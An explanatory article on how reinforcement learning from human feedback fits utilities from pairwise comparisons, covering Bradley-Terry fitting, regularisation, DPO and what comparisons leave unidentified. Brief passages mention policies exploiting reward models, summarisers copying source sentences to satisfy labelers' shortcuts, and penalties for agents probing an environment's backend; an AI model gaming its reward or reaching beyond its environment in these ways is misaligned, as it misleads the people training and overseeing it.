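# Learning utilities from pairwise human comparisons, and the distortions this brings into reinforcement learning from human feedback

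## Utilities, comparisons and the training pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models that have already learned to predict text, to make their answers more useful and less harmful. The judgments are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers fit a numerical score to many such comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The score serves as a utility, the term in economics and philosophy for a number that measures how good an outcome is to someone. Training uses all the information in the score, including the part that the comparisons don't determine.

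### From one choice to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives examples of the kind of prompt that OpenAI's customers were writing, including one that asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Suppose a language model writes two responses to it, one with five concrete steps and one with five slogans, and a paid labeler picks the steps. The record of that choice contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not whether the labeler found the choice easy or thought either response was any good.

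The record then goes into the training data of a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, the learned utility r(x, y). Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model by replacing its last layer, which scores possible next words, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, uses the gap between two scores to predict how often people would prefer the higher-scoring response. The trained network might give the concrete steps 1.3 and the slogans 0.4. The labeler supplied neither figure; both come from fitting the network to the whole dataset. The same network is then used to score responses that no person has read.

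In the last step, the reward model replaces the labeler. The language model is called the "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the actions are whole responses, and π(y|x) is the probability of writing y when the prompt is x. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels, so the labeler's reasons for choosing the concrete steps can affect the policy only through the reward model's score.

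### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes ordinal from cardinal utilities. An ordinal utility represents only the order in which someone ranks the options, so any other numbers that keep that order represent the same preferences equally well. A cardinal utility also represents the relative sizes of the gaps between options.

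Measuring those gaps requires a different kind of question, and the standard one involves a lottery. Suppose a question about a medicine has three possible answers: A confidently states a wrong dose, B tells the user to ask a pharmacist, and C gives the right dose with a full explanation. Someone who prefers C to B and B to A must choose between B for certain and a lottery that yields C with probability p and A otherwise. If the person is indifferent when p is 3/4, then B's utility is three quarters of the way from A's to C's. Setting u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1 gives u(B) = 0.75.

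John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when this procedure yields a consistent scale. Their theorem puts four conditions on a person's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the rankings never run in a circle.
- Continuity: for any middling outcome, some lottery between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change which is preferred.

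Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that the functions that represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form au + b, with a greater than zero. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary. Once two outcomes have been assigned utilities, the indifference question determines the utilities of all the others.

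A nonaffine transformation of utilities can preserve the order of the outcomes but change the choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. The table transforms the utilities above, once by an affine rule and once by cubing, and compares B with an even chance of A or C.

| | u | 4u + 1 | u³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: ask a pharmacist | 0.75 | 4 | 0.42 |
| C: right dose | 1 | 5 | 1 |
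| Expected value of an even chance of A or C | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Higher expected value | B | B | the gamble |

All three columns order every pair of answers the same way, so a labeler who always picks the better answer would produce identical data under each. Yet the gamble is worth taking only under the last column. To get the gaps between utilities right, a reward model needs further information, which in practice comes from an assumption about how the size of a gap affects how often people choose the better answer.

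People do not reliably satisfy the four conditions. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that the method relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify a single reward number, but that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold, because preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing and can be circular. This objection concerns whether a person has a true utility for the reward model to find, whereas the problem in the table arises even for someone who satisfies every condition.

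### Why a policy is a lottery

A language model samples its responses from a probability distribution, so it will often respond differently to the same prompt. A policy is therefore a lottery over responses, and a preference between policies is a preference between lotteries. Suppose one model always refers the user to a pharmacist, which gives B for certain, and a second takes the gamble, getting the dose right half the time and confidently wrong the other half. Training that maximises expected reward favours the first model if the reward is u and the second if the reward is u³.

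The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter even when C is available. Their order alone would be enough if training could set the probability of every response to every prompt separately and did nothing except maximise expected reward, because it would then put all the probability on C. Actual training meets neither condition. One set of network weights serves every prompt, so an update that makes correct doses more likely may make confident errors more likely elsewhere, and whether that trade is worth making depends on the size of each gap. The standard training objective also contains a second term besides expected reward.

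That objective is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

The first average runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy π writes to them, the second over prompts alone. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

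KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The KL divergence equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The KL weight λ sets how much reward must increase to offset a given divergence. Many papers call this weight β, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) writes it as 1/β, so the meaning of β depends on the source.

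Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the responses and stops the policy from drifting to text where the reward model's scores are unreliable. In their experiments on writing style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, so the labelers only had to judge style.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives in this form:

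π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. So the relative probability of two responses depends on the gap between their rewards. Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often and λ is 0.25. With u as the reward, the best policy produces B about 27% of the time and C 72%. With u³, which ranks the three responses in the same order, it produces B about 9% of the time and C 90%.

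Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses this solution to skip the separate reward model. It rewrites the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities and fits those directly to the comparisons. As Rawat points out, the reward difference is still implicit, so questions about what the comparisons determine still apply.

### From video clips to chatbots

Reinforcement learning ordinarily needs a programmed reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced it with people's choices between pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. Contractors spent three to five seconds on an average query and between thirty minutes and five hours on a task. This feedback was enough for agents to learn most of the tasks without access to the programmed score. With about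 an hour of feedback, agents also learned behaviours, such as a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. The researchers chose comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores in some domains.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language models, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They first asked people for absolute scores, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, so labelers instead picked the best of four texts. With 5,000 such choices the model learned to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the untrained model's 86% of the time. Summarisation worked less well, and after 60,000 choices the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model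 had learned this shortcut as well as the preference. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written reference summaries.

Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions. About 40 contract labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were precursors of chatbot assistants. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

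Comparisons don't determine where the reward's zero point lies, so each of these teams also had to set it. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned reward, noting that its position was "underdetermined". Ziegler and colleagues set its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 on text from the reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that responses written by their labelers had an average reward of 0.

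### What comparisons do in 2026

In the training pipelines that developers described in 2026, a reward model trained on comparisons is usually one of several sources of reward. The largest of the others is the verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as running code against tests or matching a mathematical answer to a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside verifiable rewards and rubrics. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, and a language model grades a response on each one and combines the grades into one number.

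NVIDIA's report on its model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls training on verifiable rewards the primary stage. A later, separate RLHF stage is meant to improve instruction-following, robustness and the quality of interaction. StepFun, a Chinese developer, makes a similar division in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), using verifiers for logic and code and a preference-trained reward model for tasks that no verifier covers. This fits Lambert's description of preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. But the boundary is not fixed, as *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) places chat and safety in the same stage of training on verifiable rewards as mathematics and software engineering.

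The comparisons come partly from people and partly from machines. For its RLHF stage, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA preference dataset, with votes from a public site where users compare chatbots and with a synthetic safety dataset. Rawat says that AI feedback, in which a language model labels the pairs, changes where the labels come from but not the optimisation objective. The question of what a comparison determines therefore still applies, although it is less clear whose preferences the answer describes. Rubrics can also depend on comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains two networks, one that writes the rubric and one that applies it, to predict which of two responses people preferred.

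Other parts of the classical recipe have become optional. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) covers five training runs with no KL term. In its tool-use run, the reward is the share of required criteria that the model meets, minus deductions, and an attempt to reach the environment's backend earns −0.25. The designers wrote down the differences in reward between outcomes themselves. Those differences may be wrong, but anyone can read and dispute them.

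In these reports, comparisons seem to be no longer the main source of reward overall, while still providing much of the reward for open-ended conversation. All of the reports come from developers that release their models' weights, and the balance may be different at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The reward model has also changed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it judges, on the grounds that such models generalise better than traditional Bradley-Terry ones and are harder for a policy to exploit. StepFun's version compares each response with a fixed reference answer and rewards the policy according to its win rate. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the win rate is an increasing but nonaffine function of the learned utility, so it preserves the ranking of responses but can change the ranking of policies that randomise between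 them. For example, if three responses have learned utilities of 0, 2 and 5, and the reference answer has a utility of 0, the responses would beat it 50%, 88% and 99% of the time. A policy that always gives the middle response has an expected utility of 2, while a policy that gives the worst and the best equally often has 2.5. Scored by win rate, the first policy earns 0.88 and the second 0.75, which reverses their ranking.

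## How a utility is fitted from pairwise choices

Two labelers may disagree about the same pair of responses, and one labeler may choose differently on another day. The usual way of fitting a utility assumes that the closer two responses are in utility, the more often labelers pick the worse one, and it infers the size of the gap from how often they do. If labelers always picked the better response, their choices would show only the order of the utilities.

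### Utility plus noise

The random utility model makes the assumption precise. Each time a person judges a response, a random error adds to its utility, and the person picks the response with the larger total. For responses i and j,

P(i beats j) = P(u_i + ε_i > u_j + ε_j) = F(u_i − u_j)

The curve F, called the link function, turns a utility gap into a choice probability. Its shape depends only on how the errors are distributed.

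The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced a model of this kind with Gaussian errors in 1927. If the two errors are independent and each has variance s², their difference is Gaussian with variance 2s². The link function is then Φ((u_i − u_j)/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

The Bradley-Terry model follows from a different error, the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). Write d for the gap u_i − u_j and suppose that i's error happens to be t. Then i wins if j's error is below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−t−d)). Averaging over all values of t, with the substitution z = e^(−t), gives

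P(i beats j) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) · e^(−z·e^(−d)) dz = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)

Ernst Zermelo worked out this model in 1929 to rate tournament players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952.

The errors can arise even when every labeler is attentive. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Sun, Shen and Ton derive the same formula from labelers who each choose with perfect consistency but have different biases, so the randomness comes from which labeler gets the pair. They note that it can also come from the act of judging. The data look the same either way, but the source of the randomness matters a good deal for what the learned utility represents when people disagree.

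Under the logistic curve, a response whose utility is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Fitting inverts the curve, converting a win rate p into the utility gap log(p/(1 − p)), known as the log-odds, so a 73% win rate becomes a gap of 1. The cardinal information in the fitted utilities comes from these win rates. For large gaps it depends on very few choices, because gaps of 4 and 5 differ by only about one win in every hundred judgments.

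The conversion from win rates to utility differences also depends on the assumed distribution of errors. If a 73% win rate defines a difference of one unit, an 88% win rate corresponds to 2.0 units under the logistic curve and 1.9 under the Gaussian, but a 99% win rate corresponds to 4.6 units under the logistic curve and 3.8 under the Gaussian. Data on any one pair fit both curves equally well.

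### From win counts to utilities

Suppose that labelers compare the three answers to the medicine question, with 100 judgments for each pair. These counts are invented:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong dose | – | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| B: ask a pharmacist | 90 | – | 30 | 120 |
| C: right dose | 93 | 70 | – | 163 |

The standard method, maximum likelihood, looks for the utilities that would have made these counts most probable. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, the logarithm of that probability is, up to a constant,

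ℓ(u) = Σ over pairs of [w_ij · log σ(u_i − u_j) + w_ji · log σ(u_j − u_i)]

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d). With n_ij for the number of times the pair met, the slope of ℓ in the direction of u_i therefore simplifies to

∂ℓ/∂u_i = Σ_j [w_ij − n_ij · σ(u_i − u_j)]

The first term is the number of wins response i had, and the second is the number the current utilities predict. Each update raises a response's utility if it won more often than predicted and lowers it if it won less often. The process stops when every response's predicted wins equal its observed wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that this matching condition was already in Zermelo's work.

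The table below shows the three utilities at the start of fitting, after one step of 0.01 times the slope, and at the optimum. All three start at zero, where the model predicts an even split of every pair. Only differences between utilities affect the likelihood, so the utilities here sum to zero by convention.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting utilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted wins | 100 | 100 | 100 |
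| Observed minus predicted | −83 | +20 | +63 |
| Utilities after one step | −0.83 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Predicted wins | 45 | 113 | 142 |
| Fitted utilities | −1.63 | 0.42 | 1.20 |
| Predicted wins | 17 | 120 | 163 |

The totals now match exactly, but the individual pairs do not. For example, the fitted model predicts that C beats A 94.4 times, where the count was 93. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of C over A must equal the log-odds of C over B plus those of B over A. In the data, the first is 2.59 and the sum is 0.85 + 2.20 = 3.05, so the fitted value falls between the two. With 100 judgments per pair, chance alone easily produces a mismatch of that size. With unlimited data, a mismatch would show that the model was wrong, but fitting it would still return an answer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that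 this answer is the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs in the data.

The fitted gaps are 2.05 between A and B and 0.78 between B and C, which puts B about 72% of the way from the worst answer to the best. No labeler stated this figure; the fit infers it from how often people pick the worse answer. The lottery question would have measured the same quantity by the risk of a wrong dose someone would accept for a chance of the full explanation. The two measures agree only if labelers' errors are equally large for every pair and follow the assumed curve. The first condition is easy to doubt, because a wrong dose may be disastrous and still hard to spot, in which case labelers will often choose it and the fitted gap will be small.

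### When one response always wins

Consistent labelers cause a different problem. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives an example in which one player beats another five times out of five. If p is the winner's probability of winning each game, the likelihood is p⁵, which is highest at p = 1, and no finite utility gap gives a probability of 1. At any finite gap, the five observed wins exceed the predicted number, so the slope stays positive and fitting keeps widening the gap.

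Finite estimates exist only if, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Lester Ford published this condition in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, in which one must be able to follow arrows from any response to any other. The condition fails if even one response is undefeated.

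The common remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large utilities. A ridge penalty subtracts c times the sum of the squared utilities from the log-likelihood, where c is a constant the analyst chooses. The same data, five wins out of five, give an estimated gap of 1.2 if c is 1, 2.8 if c is 0.1 and 4.7 if c is 0.01.

Glickman describes a version that makes the choice easier to see. It credits each side of every pair with a small number δ of imaginary wins. After a single real win, the estimated probability that the winner would win again is

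q = (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ)

An analyst who thinks one win should imply a 75% chance of another sets δ to 0.5 and gets a utility gap of 1.1. An analyst who prefers 99% sets δ to 1/98 and gets a gap of 4.6.

Early stopping has a similar effect. If training could freely move the gap from a single win, the gap would grow roughly with the logarithm of training time, and training ten times as long would add about 2.3. The size of the gap would then depend on when the developer stops. Cross-validation makes all these choices less arbitrary by holding out some comparisons and picking the setting that best predicts them. But Glickman warns that very small or one-sided datasets may not contain enough information for it.

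### One judgment per pair

A sports league can avoid most of this by playing more games. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot-ranking site with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In reward model data, the items being compared are individual responses, and each typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 judgments. But estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

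In such a dataset, every response has either won all its comparisons or lost all of them. If each response's utility were a separate free parameter, the fitted utility gap between the two responses in every pair would be infinite. Any finite gap must therefore come from regularisation, early stopping or the influence of other pairs on the fit.

The other pairs matter because a reward model doesn't give each response a free utility. Its language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers h(x, y), an internal summary of them, and the last layer takes a weighted sum:

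r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one comparison with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻ is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the language model is frozen, fitting the utility is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the summaries of the two responses. Training usually adjusts the language model as well. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the reward model gave to the outcome that didn't occur. If the reward model predicted the result with 88% confidence, the gradient has size 0.12, whereas the opposite result would have given 0.88. Because the same weights score every response, the update also changes the scores of responses with similar summaries.

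Suppose a dataset holds a thousand pairs in which one response offers concrete steps and the other offers slogans. Each pair has a different prompt and was judged once, and the steps win 730 times. A network that has learned to recognise steps and slogans, but little else about these pairs, fits the data best by giving the steps a utility about 1 higher in every pair. The 73% is a frequency across similar pairs, since one judgment can't give a frequency for a single pair.

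The learned gap therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as similar. If the steps would win 96% of the time on half of the prompts and 50% on the others, the true gaps would be about 3.2 and 0, but a network that couldn't tell the two kinds of prompt apart would assign 1 to both. A network that can tell every pair apart can instead memorise the winners and let all the gaps grow, which pushes their predicted probabilities of winning towards 1. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and keeps the gap finite by adding a KL term to the training loss.

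Sun and colleagues prove that if the true utility is a sufficiently smooth function of the summaries, the choice probabilities predicted by a suitable network trained this way approach the true ones as the data grow. But they argue that Bradley-Terry is unnecessary, because a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and they propose training an ordinary classifier to predict winners instead. The right order is enough for the common practice of sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. It is not enough for training with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy then depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

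Some interfaces ask how much better the preferred response is, and early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This also affects the gaps between fitted utilities, because "much better" and "slightly better" become the same record, and the difference has to be estimated from how often one response is chosen over the other.

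The second step is splitting ranked lists into pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but the eight pairs of neighbours imply the other 28. The Bradley-Terry loss treats all 36 as independent judgments and so overstates the evidence. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. For each choice, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to e^u, where u is the response's utility. When only two responses remain, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

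### The policy as its own reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same choice model to the policy's own probabilities. Its inventors, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took logarithms of the exact solution of the penalised objective and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ · log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an expression that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

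−log σ(λ · log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − λ · log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))

The utility of a response is now λ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. If λ is 0.25, a utility gap of 1 between two responses means that the policy's odds of producing the preferred one over the other are e⁴, or about 55, times the reference policy's odds. If λ is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. In their experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, they found that DPO worked at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning.

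The implicit gap can be large even when training has made the policy less likely to write the preferred response. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that both responses can lose probability while the ratio of preferred to rejected rises. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of 2%, and training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the other to 0.01%. With λ at 0.25, the implicit gap is about 1.15, which corresponds to a 76% win rate, yet the policy now produces the preferred response half as often. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which the labelers may never have compared.

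Infinite estimates are also more dangerous here, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one response always beats another, the best fit requires an infinite gap, so the policy must give the loser zero probability whatever the value of λ, and the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy on that pair. Small samples often produce such one-sided results even when people disagree. A response that 80% of people prefer will win all five of five judgments about a third of the time, and with one judgment per pair the observed rate is always 0% or 100%.

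On their account, underfitting partly protects ordinary RLHF, because it keeps the reward model's gaps finite and the penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, although developers can still stop training early. Their alternative replaces the log-odds with the choice probability, which cannot exceed 1. This keeps the penalty effective but changes what the utility measures, because a choice probability is a nonaffine function of the Bradley-Terry utility.

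### Choosing which pairs to compare

Human judgments cost much more than generated text, so several recent papers study which pairs are most worth labeling. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one judgment provides about the gap between two utilities is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the favourite wins. This product is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.20 at 73% and 0.02 at 98%. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) accordingly selects near-ties for labeling and proves a bound on how many labels its method needs.

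However, an evenly matched pair can still be uninformative. Comparing two nearly identical responses, for example, reveals almost nothing about other responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives two requirements for an informative pair: the responses should differ strongly in the features that the reward model uses, and the outcome should not be close to certain. These requirements conflict, because a larger difference in features usually makes the outcome more predictable. In the simplest case, with one feature of unknown weight and pairs that can differ in it by any amount, the most informative pair is far from evenly matched, with a utility gap of about 2.4 and the favourite winning 92% of the time.

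Pukdee and colleagues study the problem in terms of margin and connectivity. The margin is the size of the utility gaps, which matters because a large gap keeps its sign even if the estimate is somewhat off. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs constrain the scores that matter in use. When it is low, two reward models can rank all the training pairs the same way and still rank test pairs differently. In their synthetic experiments, rejected responses that were much too easy or much too hard to beat both lowered connectivity, and low connectivity was associated with poor accuracy.

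They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets with larger margins, which supports the case for connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, but it had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. Four datasets are also too few to separate the two influences well.

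Accuracy in this work means ranking responses in the right order, which can conflict with getting the gaps between their utilities right. In another experiment, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true utilities with evenly spaced ones in the same order and generated comparisons from those. Small samples then gave much better accuracy because the closest pairs had moved apart. But this nonaffine transformation made the ranking easier to learn by changing how much better one response was than another.

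A more direct test is the quality of the final policy, which is the criterion in Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* They propose generating many responses to each prompt, then paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. For a policy trained with DPO on n comparisons, they prove that the shortfall from the best achievable value of the penalised objective is proportional to

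(1/n) · tr(I · Σ⁻¹)

The matrix I measures how much the policy changes when its parameters move in each direction, and Σ measures how well the chosen pairs cover those directions. The trace, tr, adds up the resulting errors. Labels should therefore go where a mistake would change the policy most. The bound is tight up to constants, but it assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy class contains the best policy.

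In a synthetic test that met these assumptions, the method's shortfall was 4–44% smaller than that of one rival selection method and 58–61% smaller than that of another. Comparing the reference policy's most frequent responses, a natural default, worked poorly. Han and colleagues then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half or 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to the dataset's own preferred responses more often when the training comparisons were chosen by their method than when they were chosen arbitrarily. The gains may not hold for much larger models, which they did not test.

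Some of this research uses no human labelers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares selection methods with a language model as judge, which scores each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities and prefers the one with the higher average. That makes large experiments affordable. But if the judge gives the same scores each time, a response that is better by a quarter of a point wins every time, and so does one that is better by three points. A Bradley-Terry fit infers the gap between two responses from how often one beats the other, so it can't recover the size of the difference on any given pair from these choices. The gaps the reward model learns then come from how it generalises and when its training stops.

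## What comparisons leave open: the zero and the scale

Suppose that people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and that a developer can collect unlimited judgments on every pair of responses to a prompt. Even then, the data would not determine a utility's zero or its scale. Statisticians say that such quantities are not identified. Whether this does harm depends on how the developer uses the utility.

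### A separate zero for every prompt

Only differences between utilities affect the likelihood, so adding 10 to every fitted utility in the medicine example would not change the predicted choices. A labeler who finds all three answers useless will make the same choices as one who finds them all excellent if the utility gaps between the answers are the same.

Labelers also compare only responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add 10 to the utility of every answer to the medicine question and subtract 3 from the utility of every answer to the careers question without changing any predicted choice. For any function b of the prompt, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + b(x) fit the data equally well.

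*ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn the strength of preferences, notes that Bradley-Terry utilities are identified up to one additive constant if the comparisons connect all the items. If people compare answers within two domains but never across them, the data give no basis for comparing utilities between the domains. In RLHF, every prompt is a separate domain in this sense. A trained reward model still scores answers to different prompts, perhaps giving 2.1 to the best career advice and 1.2 to the right dose. The difference between these scores comes from the network's starting weights, its regularisation and the way it generalises.

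### Careful judges and strong preferences

The scale is open because people differ in how reliably they choose the option they prefer. With a choice sensitivity β, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(β · (u_i − u_j))

Only the product of β and the utility gap affects the choices. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities as they were, so these three judges produce identical data:

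| | β | Utility gap | Product | Win rate of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge, mild preference | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Intermediate judge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Careless judge, strong preference | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 88% |

Standard reward models set β to 1, so they measure reward in units of the labelers' noise. A reward gap of 1 is the difference at which the higher-reward response wins 73% of comparisons.

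*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on personalising models, uses another convention. It estimates a person's weights on several rewards together with a temperature, which is 1/β. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number changes no choice probability, so the method requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. These constraints are enough to recover the relative weights if the compared responses differ in sufficiently varied ways. If the more accurate response were always longer by a matching amount, the data would determine only the sum of the weights on accuracy and length.

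Judgments of single responses can supply what comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each response has a mean utility and its own standard deviation. Comparisons leave open a constant in the means and a common scale for the means and deviations, so the paper adds labels that indicate whether a response's utility exceeds fixed thresholds. Two thresholds are enough in principle, just as the freezing and boiling points are enough to calibrate a thermometer. If people call a response "acceptable" 84% of the time and "excellent" 16% of the time, and the developer places those thresholds at 0 and 1, the response's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.5. This method depends on people applying the same standard of "acceptable" to every prompt, which may be harder than comparing two answers.

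Sensitivity may also vary from person to person. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each crowdworker a sensitivity β_s between −1 and 1. A value of 1 describes an ideal annotator, 0 someone who clicks at random and −1 someone who systematically reverses the labels. The model assumes that all workers share one set of utilities, which makes their relative sensitivities identifiable. If one worker picks the better of two responses 88% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time, the log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the first worker is about four times as sensitive. The common scale remains open, and the method fixes it by giving the utilities a root-mean-square size of 1. Because the model allows negative sensitivities, reversing the sign of every utility and every sensitivity fits the data equally well. Choosing between the two versions requires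 an outside assumption, such as that most workers are honest.

If the workers don't share the same utilities, the same two win rates could also arise because the first worker cares four times as much about the difference between the options. No number of comparisons can show whether that worker cares more or answers more carefully. This is a serious obstacle for any rule that adds up or trades off different people's utilities.

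### Which changes matter to a policy

A change to the utility is harmless if it leaves the ranking of policies alone. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two rewards r and r′ rank all policies by expected reward in the same way if and only if

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x)

where a is a single positive number for all prompts and b(x) can be different for each.

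The proof relies on expected reward being linear in the policy's probabilities. A policy that follows π₁ half the time and π₂ the other half has an expected reward equal to the average of theirs, under any reward function. If r and r′ rank all policies alike, some increasing function converts expected r into expected r′. That function must preserve averages, so it is a straight line, and a is its slope. The remainder, r′ − a·r, must then have the same expected value under every policy. Changing the policy's response to one prompt cannot change that value, so the remainder must be the same for all responses to that prompt, which makes it a function b(x) of the prompt alone.

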